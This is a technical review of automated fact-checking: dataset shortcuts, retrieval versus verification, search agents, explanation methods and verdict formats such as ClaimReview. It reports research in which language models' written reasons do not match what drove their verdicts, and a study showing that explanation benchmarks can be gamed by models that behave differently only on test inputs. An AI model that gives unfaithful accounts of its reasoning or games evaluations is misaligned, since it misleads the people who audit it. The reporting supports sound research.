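A developer can test whether a dataset requires evidence by training a classifier on the claims and their verdicts without the documents. If this claim-only baseline does clearly better than guessing, something in the claims' wording predicts the verdict, so the dataset contains a shortcut.

Crowdworkers wrote the claims in FEVER by altering sentences from Wikipedia, often as little as possible, and an easy way to make a sentence false is to negate it. *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) cites a 2019 analysis that criticised such claims for lexical biases, including too many explicit negations. A model could then learn to answer "refuted" when a claim contains "not", whatever the evidence contains.

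The test is harder to interpret for a large language model, which may have memorized the facts or the fact-check itself during pretraining. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter, and reports that models did worse on claims published after their knowledge cutoff.

### Early evidence on transfer

Pan and colleagues tested the verifier separately from the retriever. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on others, supplying the evidence each time. Their 11 datasets covered six domains, including Wikipedia, climate, science and health. Even with the best training set from another dataset, the macro F1 score was about a fifth lower, on average, than when the model was trained on the test dataset's own claims. Many wording-based detectors lose more than that, but this test did not include finding the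 evidence.

Several factors mattered:

- **Size.** Models trained on FEVER's 145,000 artificial claims transferred surprisingly well to real ones. On SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, such a model scored 0.56, compared with 0.54 for a model trained on SciFact's own 868 training examples. When Pan and colleagues limited every training set to 800 examples, the advantage of artificial claims disappeared.
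- **Length of evidence.** Models trained on single sentences of evidence generally transferred better than models trained on whole passages.
- **Labels.** Refuted claims were usually the hardest to identify. Without the "not enough information" label, the FEVER model's score on SciFact rose from 0.56 to 0.87, partly because choosing between two labels is easier.
- **A few local examples.** With 50 labelled claims per verdict from SciFact, the three-label score rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

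Starting from a model pretrained on biology papers also helped on climate, science and health claims. Generating artificial training claims for the new domain helped too, although about 30% of them did not match their intended label.

### Four datasets under one protocol

Usmanova and colleagues tested both stages together by running nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. Two of the models, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, had come first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same dataset. Teams had to use open-weight models that fit on a 23-gigabyte graphics processor and took no more than a minute per claim, so these two are not the strongest systems available.

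The table shows macro F1 scores. Longformer, a transformer for long texts, and the word-based logistic regression received only the claims as input, but the researchers trained both models on each dataset.

| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
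| Longformer | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Retrieved | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | Retrieved | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact by a wide margin, but it did slightly worse than random guessing on ClimateCheck. Retrieval explains part of the difference. SANCTUARY's top five results included 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck has a far larger collection, and its claims share about half as many words with their evidence.

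Llama's results depended on whether it received evidence. With the claims alone, its accuracy was 0.64 on AVeriTeC and 0.24 on ClimateFEVER, where it labelled more than 85% of claims "refuted" although fewer than 20% were. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy rose to 0.71 and 0.44 respectively. Evidence therefore corrected much of the problem on ClimateFEVER, but it made the same model worse on ClimateCheck.

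#### Why claim-only models won on ClimateCheck

The two claim-only classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on ClimateCheck and the shared-task systems were not. Their training data may also have included the test claims. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 958 distinct claims, most of them paired with several abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues list 3,199 "claims", so they were probably counting pairs. The claim-only accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 605, which is about a fifth of the 3,023 pairs in the dataset's training portion, so the researchers probably held out a fifth of those pairs for testing. If they split the pairs at random, most test claims also appeared in training with a different abstract, and a classifier could do well by memorizing the claims.

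Each ClimateCheck verdict applies to a claim paired with one abstract, so the same claim can be "supported" by one abstract and have "not enough information" in another. A system that retrieves a different abstract may judge the claim correctly against that abstract and still disagree with the label. Llama's accuracies with evidence are consistent with a test set of 142 items, not 605, so the results with and without evidence probably come from different test sets.

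Evidence-based systems can work on this dataset. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran a shared task on it in early 2026, and the best team's verifier had a weighted F1 score of 0.74 on annotated pairs, which isn't comparable with the macro F1 scores above. After fine-tuning on the dataset, the team's retriever placed 44% of the relevant abstracts in its top five, nearly four times SANCTUARY's share in the other study. The verifier was a general language model with no fine-tuning for the task, so most of the adaptation was in the retriever.

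#### The winner depends on the measure

On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY's accuracy was 0.71 and AIC CTU's was 0.61, although AIC CTU had won the competition. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) explains that the official score counts a verdict only if it is correct and the retrieved evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence. By that measure, AIC CTU scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22. Similarity depends largely on matching words, so a system could find good evidence that the annotators never cited and receive no credit.

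Two language models reviewed 40 of the errors in the study, and both classed 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat gaps of less than about five points on any of these measures as possible label noise.

### Is the search or the judgement to blame?

When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the annotators' evidence instead of retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

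That fits ClimateFEVER, where the gains were largest, better than ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, a 15-point gain would raise the larger Llama model from 35% to about 50%, still below the 54% it scored from the claims alone and Longformer's 62%. Finding the right abstract is evidently not enough if the verifier can't connect it to the post, or if the label reflects a different rule.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on small samples. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

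| What the model received | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 | 38 |
| Claim and documents from one search | 24 | 33 |
| Claim and documents from up to two searches | 30 | 31 |
| Claim and annotated evidence | 55 | 39 |

Poor search results more than halved the number of correct answers on AVeriTeC. The model's instructions probably resembled the ones given to Llama, which call for a verdict based on the evidence, so some of the new errors may have been reasonable answers of "not enough information" to irrelevant documents, even if the dataset's label differs. The model may have relied heavily on memory for the 51 claims it got right without evidence, since AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks. On ClimateCheck, the right evidence added only one correct answer.

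Pavlíček and colleagues separated searching for evidence from verifying claims more carefully, using a Qwen model with 9 billion weights and 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. They first searched small collections containing only annotated evidence. A single search gave the verifier the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and accuracy was 81%, 74% and 65% on the three datasets. When they searched the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

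Some errors occurred after search had found the complete evidence. With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18 it reached a definite verdict, which the system's own validation rules then overturned. One of these was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule replaced it with "not enough information".

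These figures come from one small model, and the researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but readers could not tell whether it did from a score for the whole system.

### Agents that decide what to search for

In the strongest systems of 2026, a language model writes a query, reads some of the results, and decides whether to search again or give a verdict. These systems have closed much of the gap between automatic search and annotated evidence on AVeriTeC, but they have made little progress on climate claims.

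In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to make these decisions, using claims from AVeriTeC, SciFact and a third dataset of numerical claims. The agent could make up to 30 searches and page visits per claim, and averaged nine. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim so that the agent could not simply look up the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

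| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 53.4 | 79.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 77.0 | 79.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 57.8 | 68.6 | 42.3 |
| OpenFC | 75.4 | 89.9 | 47.2 |

Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost 24 points on AVeriTeC, but did not raise it on SciFact and slightly lowered it on Climate-FEVER. Some of the AVeriTeC gain may come from reading published verdicts, because GPT-5.4 used its provider's search tool and the researchers describe blocking fact-checking sites only for agents that used the researchers' own tool. OpenFC came close to the same accuracy with those sites blocked.

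OpenFC's gains from training also depended on the domain. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the three datasets it had trained on and 14 points on three others, with a gain of only five on Climate-FEVER. The SciFact result is not comparable with SANCTUARY's, because Wang and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information". They reasoned that this label means only that SciFact's abstracts contain no answer, and an agent that searches the whole web may well find one. Climate-FEVER has a similar problem, since its labels depend on a few Wikipedia sentences per claim. An agent that finds better evidence elsewhere can lose points for it, so the labels may partly explain the small gain on climate claims.

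Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, improved an agent without training it by turning the news agency AFP's fact-checking guidelines into instructions the agent could consult while it worked. Accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by two to five points with each of four language models, and the best reached 76.9%. Chen and colleagues cite accuracies of 54% to 73% for earlier agents and over 81.6% for systems with annotated evidence. Their best result is therefore about five points below the systems with annotated evidence, although the figures come from different models.

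Accuracy makes these systems look better than they are, because most AVeriTeC claims are false. In the sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time. OpenFC's macro F1 score on AVeriTeC, which weights rare and common verdicts equally, was only 0.52.

Not every agent depends heavily on its searches. When Cui and colleagues removed web search from their agent, accuracy fell by only about four points on FakeNewsNet and LIAR. Most of the correct answers must have come from the language model's existing knowledge or from cues in the wording.

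Results on the open web are lower. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on 199 recent claims, some with images, using live search restricted to pages older than the claim. Accuracy was between 47% and 63%, depending on the language model. The guidelines helped there too, but they could make the agent too strict. One AVeriTeC claim was that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. The agent without guidelines found estimates of 53% to 54% and accepted the claim, which matched the label. The agent with guidelines looked for statistics confirming the exact figure for 2020, found none, and answered "not enough information".

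## Why the reasons for a verdict are hard to recover

With some detectors, anyone who doubts a verdict can easily find the reason for it. A linear classifier, like the one Verma used to audit the ISOT corpus, scores a text by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose the weights toward "fake" are 0.4 for "garlic", 1.1 for "cures", 0 for "the" and 0.5 for "flu". "Garlic cures the flu" then has a raw score of 2.0, which corresponds to a 0.88 probability of being fake. More than half of the raw score comes from "cures", and without that word the probability would be 0.71.

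A fine-tuned transformer can return the same 0.88 without any such sum over words. Its last layer adds up terms from the opening marker's vector, into which the earlier layers have already mixed information from every token. *Order in the Court* (2021) points out that, after this mixing, the vector at a word's position may no longer represent that word. The effect of "cures" also depends on the words around it, so the word has no fixed weight to look up. A developer can print all 110 million weights, but nobody can work out the reason for a verdict by reading them.

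"The reason" can also mean three different things.

- **Which parts of the input mattered?** Perhaps the label would change if someone deleted "cures".
- **What did the model compute?** Perhaps some layers respond to health advice and others to short, unattributed statements.
- **Is the claim false?** That depends on medical evidence about garlic and flu.

An answer to the first question doesn't answer the third. In *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025), two explanation methods both identified "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake" as the words behind a detector's classifications, but an accurate report about a vaccine hoax could contain all three. Even in the linear classifier, where the first two questions are fully answered, "cures" has its weight only because the word was more common in the training texts labelled "fake".

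### Dividing the credit among words

Most explanation methods for detectors address the first question. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the detector's weights:

1. It makes many variants of the text by deleting random words.
2. It runs the detector on each variant.
3. It fits a small linear model that predicts the detector's scores from the words present.
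4. It displays the words with the largest weights in that linear model.

In step 3, LIME minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the detector's score for variant z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for variants closer to the original text. The result is a readable sum, but it describes the substitute. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector is highly non-linear even around a single text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), therefore stresses the need to know how closely the substitute matches the original near that text.

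Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are words and the payout is the detector's score. A word's credit is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty text:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. |S| is the number of words in S, n is the number of words in the text, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present.

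For a hypothetical text of two words, A and B, the score is 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 0.8 with both.

- A: [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.6)] / 2 = 0.3
- B: [(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.9)] / 2 = 0

The credits add up to 0.3, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither, as Shapley values always do. But B's credit is zero, even though B raises the score by 0.1 on its own and lowers it by 0.1 when A is present. Someone who saw only the credits would wrongly conclude that the detector ignores B.

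The number of sets doubles with every extra word. An article of 415 words, the average in Verma's corpus, has about 10¹²⁵ of them, so software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) compared explanation methods, using 100 partly masked versions of each article for SHAP and about 1,000 for LIME. It also tested integrated gradients, which, unlike SHAP and LIME, needs access to the network. This method changes the input in small steps from a blank text to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token at each step.

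Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Deleting B from the full text raises the score by 0.1, while B's Shapley value is 0, because the two figures measure slightly different things. Disagreements can be large. In an example in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), no two methods ranked the same four tokens as most important, and 12 of the 13 tokens were in at least one method's top four. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the most agreement between SHAP and LIME, and the least in comparisons that involved integrated gradients or a similar method. Users of a product that highlights words with only one method don't see this disagreement.

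### Faithful or only plausible

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's output, and plausible if it matches the reasons a person would give. "This sentence makes an unsupported medical claim" is a plausible explanation of the garlic verdict. But if the detector had learned to flag short texts, the faithful explanation would be "this sentence is short".

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with deletion tests. They delete the words that an explanation ranks highest, run the model again and record the drop in its score, which they call comprehensiveness. They also record the drop when they keep only those words, which they call sufficiency. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the linear garlic example, deleting "cures" lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.71, so comprehensiveness is 0.17. Keeping only "cures" gives 0.75,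 so sufficiency is 0.13. An explanation that ranked "the" first would do badly on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.38.

Siwek and colleagues applied these tests to two older types of network trained on ISOT: an LSTM, which processes an article word by word, and a convolutional network (CNN), which responds to short phrases.

| Method | LSTM, comprehensiveness | LSTM, sufficiency | CNN, comprehensiveness | CNN, sufficiency |
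|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.287 | 0.201 |
| LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.173 | 0.226 |
| SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.127 | 0.399 |

SHAP was the best method for the LSTM and the worst for the CNN, so a developer can't rely on one method for every detector. The absolute values are harder to interpret, partly because the formulas use the probability that an article is true. For a correctly flagged fake article, deleting the words that led to the verdict should raise that probability, which counts as a negative result and may cancel out a good result on a real article. The sample was probably small too, since another reported average fits a sample of 60 articles. Siwek and colleagues warn that blanking out words creates unnatural texts, which can distort a network's behaviour, and advise against comparing scores between networks.

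Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested explanations of models that check claims against evidence. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, BART, on FEVER and ranked the input tokens by Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. All three rankings did better than a random choice of tokens in deletion tests.

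The researchers then compared the rankings with the words that human annotators had marked as important. For BERT, agreement with the annotators was 58% for Shapley values, 57% for attention and 61% for integrated gradients, but 63% for random tokens. For BART, all three methods also agreed with the annotators less than random tokens did. Since the same rankings had passed the deletion tests, the mismatch probably comes partly from the models, which seem to rely on words that people wouldn't choose. Judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible is therefore risky, because a method that always highlighted the words people expect would look better but hide what the model was using.

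Single words may also be the wrong unit for checking a claim, because the verdict depends on how the claim relates to the evidence. When the explanations paired phrases from the claim with phrases from the evidence, agreement with the annotators rose to between 67% and 72% for BERT. However, random phrase pairs scored 67.5%, and the phrase-pair explanations generally did worse than single-word ones on comprehensiveness.

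Deletion tests can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds an algorithm that recognises the altered texts used in these tests and changes the model's output only on them. On one dataset, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness score from 0.16 to 0.66, while the model's F1 score on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2%. The comprehensiveness score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. This shows that a high score depends on how the model behaves on altered texts, which do not occur in ordinary use.

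### Does attention explain a prediction?

A network with attention combines several vectors into one by taking a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to 1. These attention weights are a tempting source of explanations because the model already computes them and a large weight looks like a sign of importance.

*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019), an influential misinformation detector, was trained on news articles together with readers' comments, and displayed the comments with the largest weights as its explanation. In an example from *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019), an unrelated comment had a weight of 0.0080, less than that of a comment that gave a reason to doubt the story. dEFEND was 28.2% better than rival methods on a measure of how high the explanatory comments ranked. That result concerns only how plausible the explanations are, since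 a comment can explain very well why a story is false and still have had little influence on the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights fail two tests that a faithful explanation should pass. They mostly studied LSTMs with a single attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and news topics.

First, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. They compared the two rankings using a correlation in which 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the same order. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately.

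Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with either set. The two words can't both be the main reason for that output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

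In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their second argument. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished between *an* explanation and *the* explanation. If several sets of weights lead to the same output, the set that the network used can still help explain how it reached that output.

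Their experiments support this. On two of the news tasks, forcing all the weights to be equal barely reduced the F1 score (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). Changing the weights on those tasks proves little, because the network doesn't need attention for them. They also trained a small network that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed attention weights that it hadn't learned itself. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, its F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, and 0.503 with misleading weights from a network trained to produce them. The LSTM's weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. On records about anaemia, though, the misleading weights worked just as well as the LSTM's (0.932 and 0.931).

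The two sides were partly arguing about what the word "explanation" should mean, and neither tested the kind of transformer that most detectors now use. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the second point, noting that the networks in the debate had a single attention mechanism. The smaller version of BERT has 144, twelve in each layer. Later results on transformers are mixed. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), methods that used only attention did notably worse than SHAP on deletion-type measures, while a method that combined attention with Shapley values was competitive. In the FEVER experiments, attention from one carefully chosen part of BERT gave the most comprehensive word rankings. Attention weights can therefore be useful for building explanations, but a developer who displays them as reasons should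 first check them with a deletion test on that detector.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than highlighted words but harder to connect to the verdict. The model generates an explanation like any other text, by choosing likely words, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the computation that led to the verdict.

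An explanation that a model writes after its verdict can't have influenced that verdict. Reasoning written first can influence the verdict, since the verdict then depends on a text that includes the reasoning, but it doesn't have to. For example, the small Qwen model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, and then entered "supported" as its verdict.

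Researchers test such explanations by changing the input. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes altering a factor that is decisive according to the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those mentioned in its explanations. In tests of three language models on two question-answering datasets, it found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

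#### Do explanations mention what changed the model's uncertainty?

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 9 to 14 billion weights on 600 claims with evidence from each of two datasets. The models had to give a verdict and explain what made them more or less certain of it.

The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, then measured how much the model's uncertainty changed and whether its explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the words that changed the uncertainty most, so the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its being mentioned should be positive. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was negative for every model on both datasets, between −0.03 and −0.13. The explanations mentioned influential words slightly less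 often than words that made little difference.

The paper also offers a remedy, in which a program uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that seem to matter, and labels each pair as agreeing or conflicting. The model then has to explain its uncertainty in terms of these pairs. This made the correlations zero or positive, but the highest was 0.102, so even in the best case the size of the change accounted for about 1% of the variation in which words the explanations mentioned. The test is narrow, because a good short explanation might leave out a stray adjective. Larger models might also do better. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model's fluent explanation of its uncertainty is accurate.

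#### Do all the steps contribute?

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, examined rationales that typically had more than ten steps. They deleted one step at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the verdict:

Δ = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps except one)

A positive Δ means the step supported the verdict. In rationales that led to correct verdicts, 43% of steps had a negative Δ, and most values were close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that many steps are useless or even harmful. "Useless" is the safer reading, because about half the steps would fall slightly below zero even if none had any real effect.

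They also looked for the smallest number of steps needed to support the verdict. Two steps were enough in only 2.8% of the rationales, and four or fewer in 12.9%. But the criterion, as printed, multiplies a negative logarithm by 0.99, so the selected steps must give the verdict a slightly higher probability than the full rationale does. If the full rationale gives it 90.0%, the selected steps have to reach 90.1%. A more lenient threshold would probably have produced larger shares.

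Two large Qwen models wrote the rationales, but a smaller one, with 4 billion weights, seems to have calculated the probabilities. If so, the experiment shows how useful the steps are to another model, not what determined the verdict of the model that wrote them. A long rationale can look thorough even if most of its steps could be removed without affecting the outcome. Reasoning at length also had a drawback, because models trained to do it tended to label more claims as fake. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single failed check among many was often enough for a model to call a claim fake.

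#### Right verdict, different reasons

Written reasons can also be judged on whether they justify the verdict, which is separate from faithfulness. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) used 84 false claims that misrepresent the real scientific studies they cite. They gave the models the full study and a detailed prompt, then split each explanation into the study's context, its findings, the mismatch with the claim and the type of fallacy. They compared these parts with a review by experts from the fact-checking site HealthFeedback.

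| Model | Answers of "incorrect" (the right verdict) | Claims with reasoning that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 8.3% |

Two models had almost the same success rate, but one reasoned like the experts twice as often as the other. Reasoning that differs from the experts' can still be sound, because a study can fail to support a claim in several ways. Only 19% of GPT-5's 158 separate lines of reasoning matched the experts', but 82% were acceptable when the researchers also counted those that were grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient. GPT-5 broke down the explanations and was one of the three models that judged them. This may have favoured its own wording, although one of the researchers checked the grounding by hand.

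An explanation that passes this test gives a reader good grounds for rejecting the claim, even if the model reached the verdict another way. It gives less assurance that the model will judge the next claim correctly, because the process that produced the verdict might not work there. Other explanations provide neither good grounds nor assurance. *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese fact-checking benchmark, includes a category for rationales that models make up with no basis in real-world information.

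### Using explanations to find shortcuts

The reasons behind a verdict matter most when someone wants to reuse a detector. Suppose two detectors both label the garlic sentence "fake", one because it learned to recognise unsupported medical claims and the other because the fake texts in its training data were short. An in-domain test would score both verdicts the same. On a new dataset of short, accurate health advice, the second detector would fail, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier verdicts.

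An explanation can reveal that a classifier relies on features that won't generalise. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. The explanation method LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. After the researchers removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often, which wouldn't have worked on other forums either. In further experiments, people without machine learning expertise used LIME to pick the classifier that would generalise better, and to improve a poor one by removing misleading words.

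The same check can be useful after a developer adapts a detector to a new domain. *Explainable Misinformation Detection across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Joshi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial training to transfer a COVID-19 detector between platforms, then applied LIME to its labels on the new platform. The words LIME highlights can show a developer whether the detector still depends on expressions peculiar to the old platform.

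Word-based explanations are bad at revealing some shortcuts, however. Haroon suspected that a detector of Urdu fake news had learned to use article length. If so, LIME would give small scores to many words and never list length, because it can only score words. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where no single patch explains why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". House style is also hard to spot when it is spread over thousands of words, as in ISOT. A list of ten harmless-looking words is therefore weak evidence that a detector has no shortcut. The tests that change a text's facts or reverse a shortcut provide stronger evidence, because they measure the detector's behaviour directly.

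Other kinds of explanation depend on material that may not exist for a new claim. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, point out that summarizing a fact-check requires someone to have written one, and that explaining a verdict by similar cases requires similar cases with human labels. The ten professional fact-checkers they interviewed wanted explanations that refer to specific evidence, trace the steps to the verdict and point out what is uncertain or missing. A system can meet part of that request by recording which sources and programs it used, without anyone having to interpret a network's weights.

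## Why other programs cannot use the output, and a shared format for verdicts

A record of sources and steps helps another program only if that program can interpret it, and a typical fine-tuned detector returns much less than that. For "Garlic cures the flu", the output might be:

`{"label": "fake", "score": 0.88}`

This is valid JSON, a common notation for exchanging data, so almost any program can read it. But JSON only specifies how to write names and values, not what they mean. Suppose another detector returns `{"credibility": 0.12}` for the same sentence. The two detectors may agree, or the 0.12 may be a rating of the website where the sentence appeared. A programmer has to find out which is true and then write a converter. Ten systems that each use their own format need up to 90 converters, one in each direction for every pair. With a shared format they need only 20, because each system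 needs one converter to the shared format and one from it.

A program that receives a verdict needs at least six pieces of information to use it safely.

| Information | Why the receiving program needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim judged | An article contains many statements, and only one may be false |
| The scale | The program must know the range, which end means "true", and whether the scale measures veracity, credibility or something else |
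| The evidence | Another program, or a person, may want to check it |
| The author | Some reviewers deserve more trust than others |
| The date | New evidence can make a verdict out of date |
| The confidence | A middling score could mean "half true" or "no idea" |

The output "fake, 0.88" leaves out the first five. It appears to contain the sixth, but the 0.88 is both the rating and the confidence, so the program can't separate them.

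### Label sets that do not line up

Even a program that knows which scale a verdict uses may be unable to convert it to another scale. PolitiFact's "half-true", one of its six grades, describes the claim, whereas "not enough information", one of FEVER's three classes, describes the evidence. Neither label has an equivalent in the other scheme. A converter that turned both into 0.5 would treat a claim that can't be checked as if it had been found partly true. A 5 on GossipCop's scale from 0 to 10 would match "half-true" only if both sites used the middle of their scales in the same way.

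Conversion also destroys information. Once a developer has reduced six grades to "real" and "fake", nobody can use the new labels to tell which "real" claims were graded half-true, or to apply a different cutoff.

### ClaimReview

Fact-checkers have had a shared format for their own verdicts, ClaimReview, since 2015. It is part of Schema.org, a public vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages. A fact-checker adds a short block of code to an article so that other programs can read the verdict without interpreting the prose. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, a guide for website owners, gives an invented example.

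| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | A short summary of the claim | "The world is flat" |
| itemReviewed | Who made the claim, when and where | Square World Society, 20 June 2024, with a link |
| author | Who checked the claim | Example.com science watch |
| url | The address of the fact-check | A link |
| reviewRating | The verdict in words, with an optional number and the ends of its scale | "False", 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 |

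This covers the claim, the scale and the author. The evidence stays in the linked article, where a person can read it but a simple program can't. Google's list of fields doesn't include one for confidence, and the example gives the date of the claim but not the date of the check.

ClaimReview also leaves the choice of rating scheme to each fact-checker. Google requires a verdict in words and only recommends a number. One of its example verdicts is "Mostly true in the specifics, although the overall claim is somewhat misleading". This helps a reader, but a program needs a rule for placing it on a scale. Denaux and Gomez-Perez needed about 50 lines of code to convert the numbers in ClaimReview data and another 150 to convert the words. The code for the words covered about 100 different verdicts, such as "this is exaggerated", and about 20 patterns, such as any verdict beginning with "wrong".

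The claim field is also ambiguous. *Basic Usage of Claim Review*, a guide from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, notes that Google describes the field as a summary of "the claim", while Schema.org's definition refers to "claims". Two fact-checkers can also summarise the same claim in different words, so a program cannot easily tell that their verdicts concern the same claim. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021) recommends adding links to Wikidata, a public database that gives each person, place and concept its own identifier. These identifiers would make it easier to match people and places across fact-checks, but two fact-checks about the same minister may still assess different claims.

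#### Combining the verdicts

Researchers have built databases that do this conversion once for everyone. ClaimsKG collected claims from 13 fact-checking websites and reduced their ratings to four classes: true, false, mixture and other. Its last release, in January 2023, had just under 75,000 claims. GESIS, the German research institute that hosts ClaimsKG, has published counts for each site, which add up to about 41,500 false claims (56%), 16,300 mixtures, 8,900 true claims and 7,800 others. One website contributed 10,502 of the mixtures, presumably because it has several intermediate grades, which the merged class does not distinguish.

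*CimpleKG* describes a newer database that is updated daily from 77 fact-checking organisations and contains more than 203,000 checked claims in 26 languages. It is much larger than ClaimsKG, but still tiny compared with what people post online. These databases contain the verdicts of human fact-checkers, so they do not make a detector's own output easier to interpret.

### What happened to ClaimReview in Google Search

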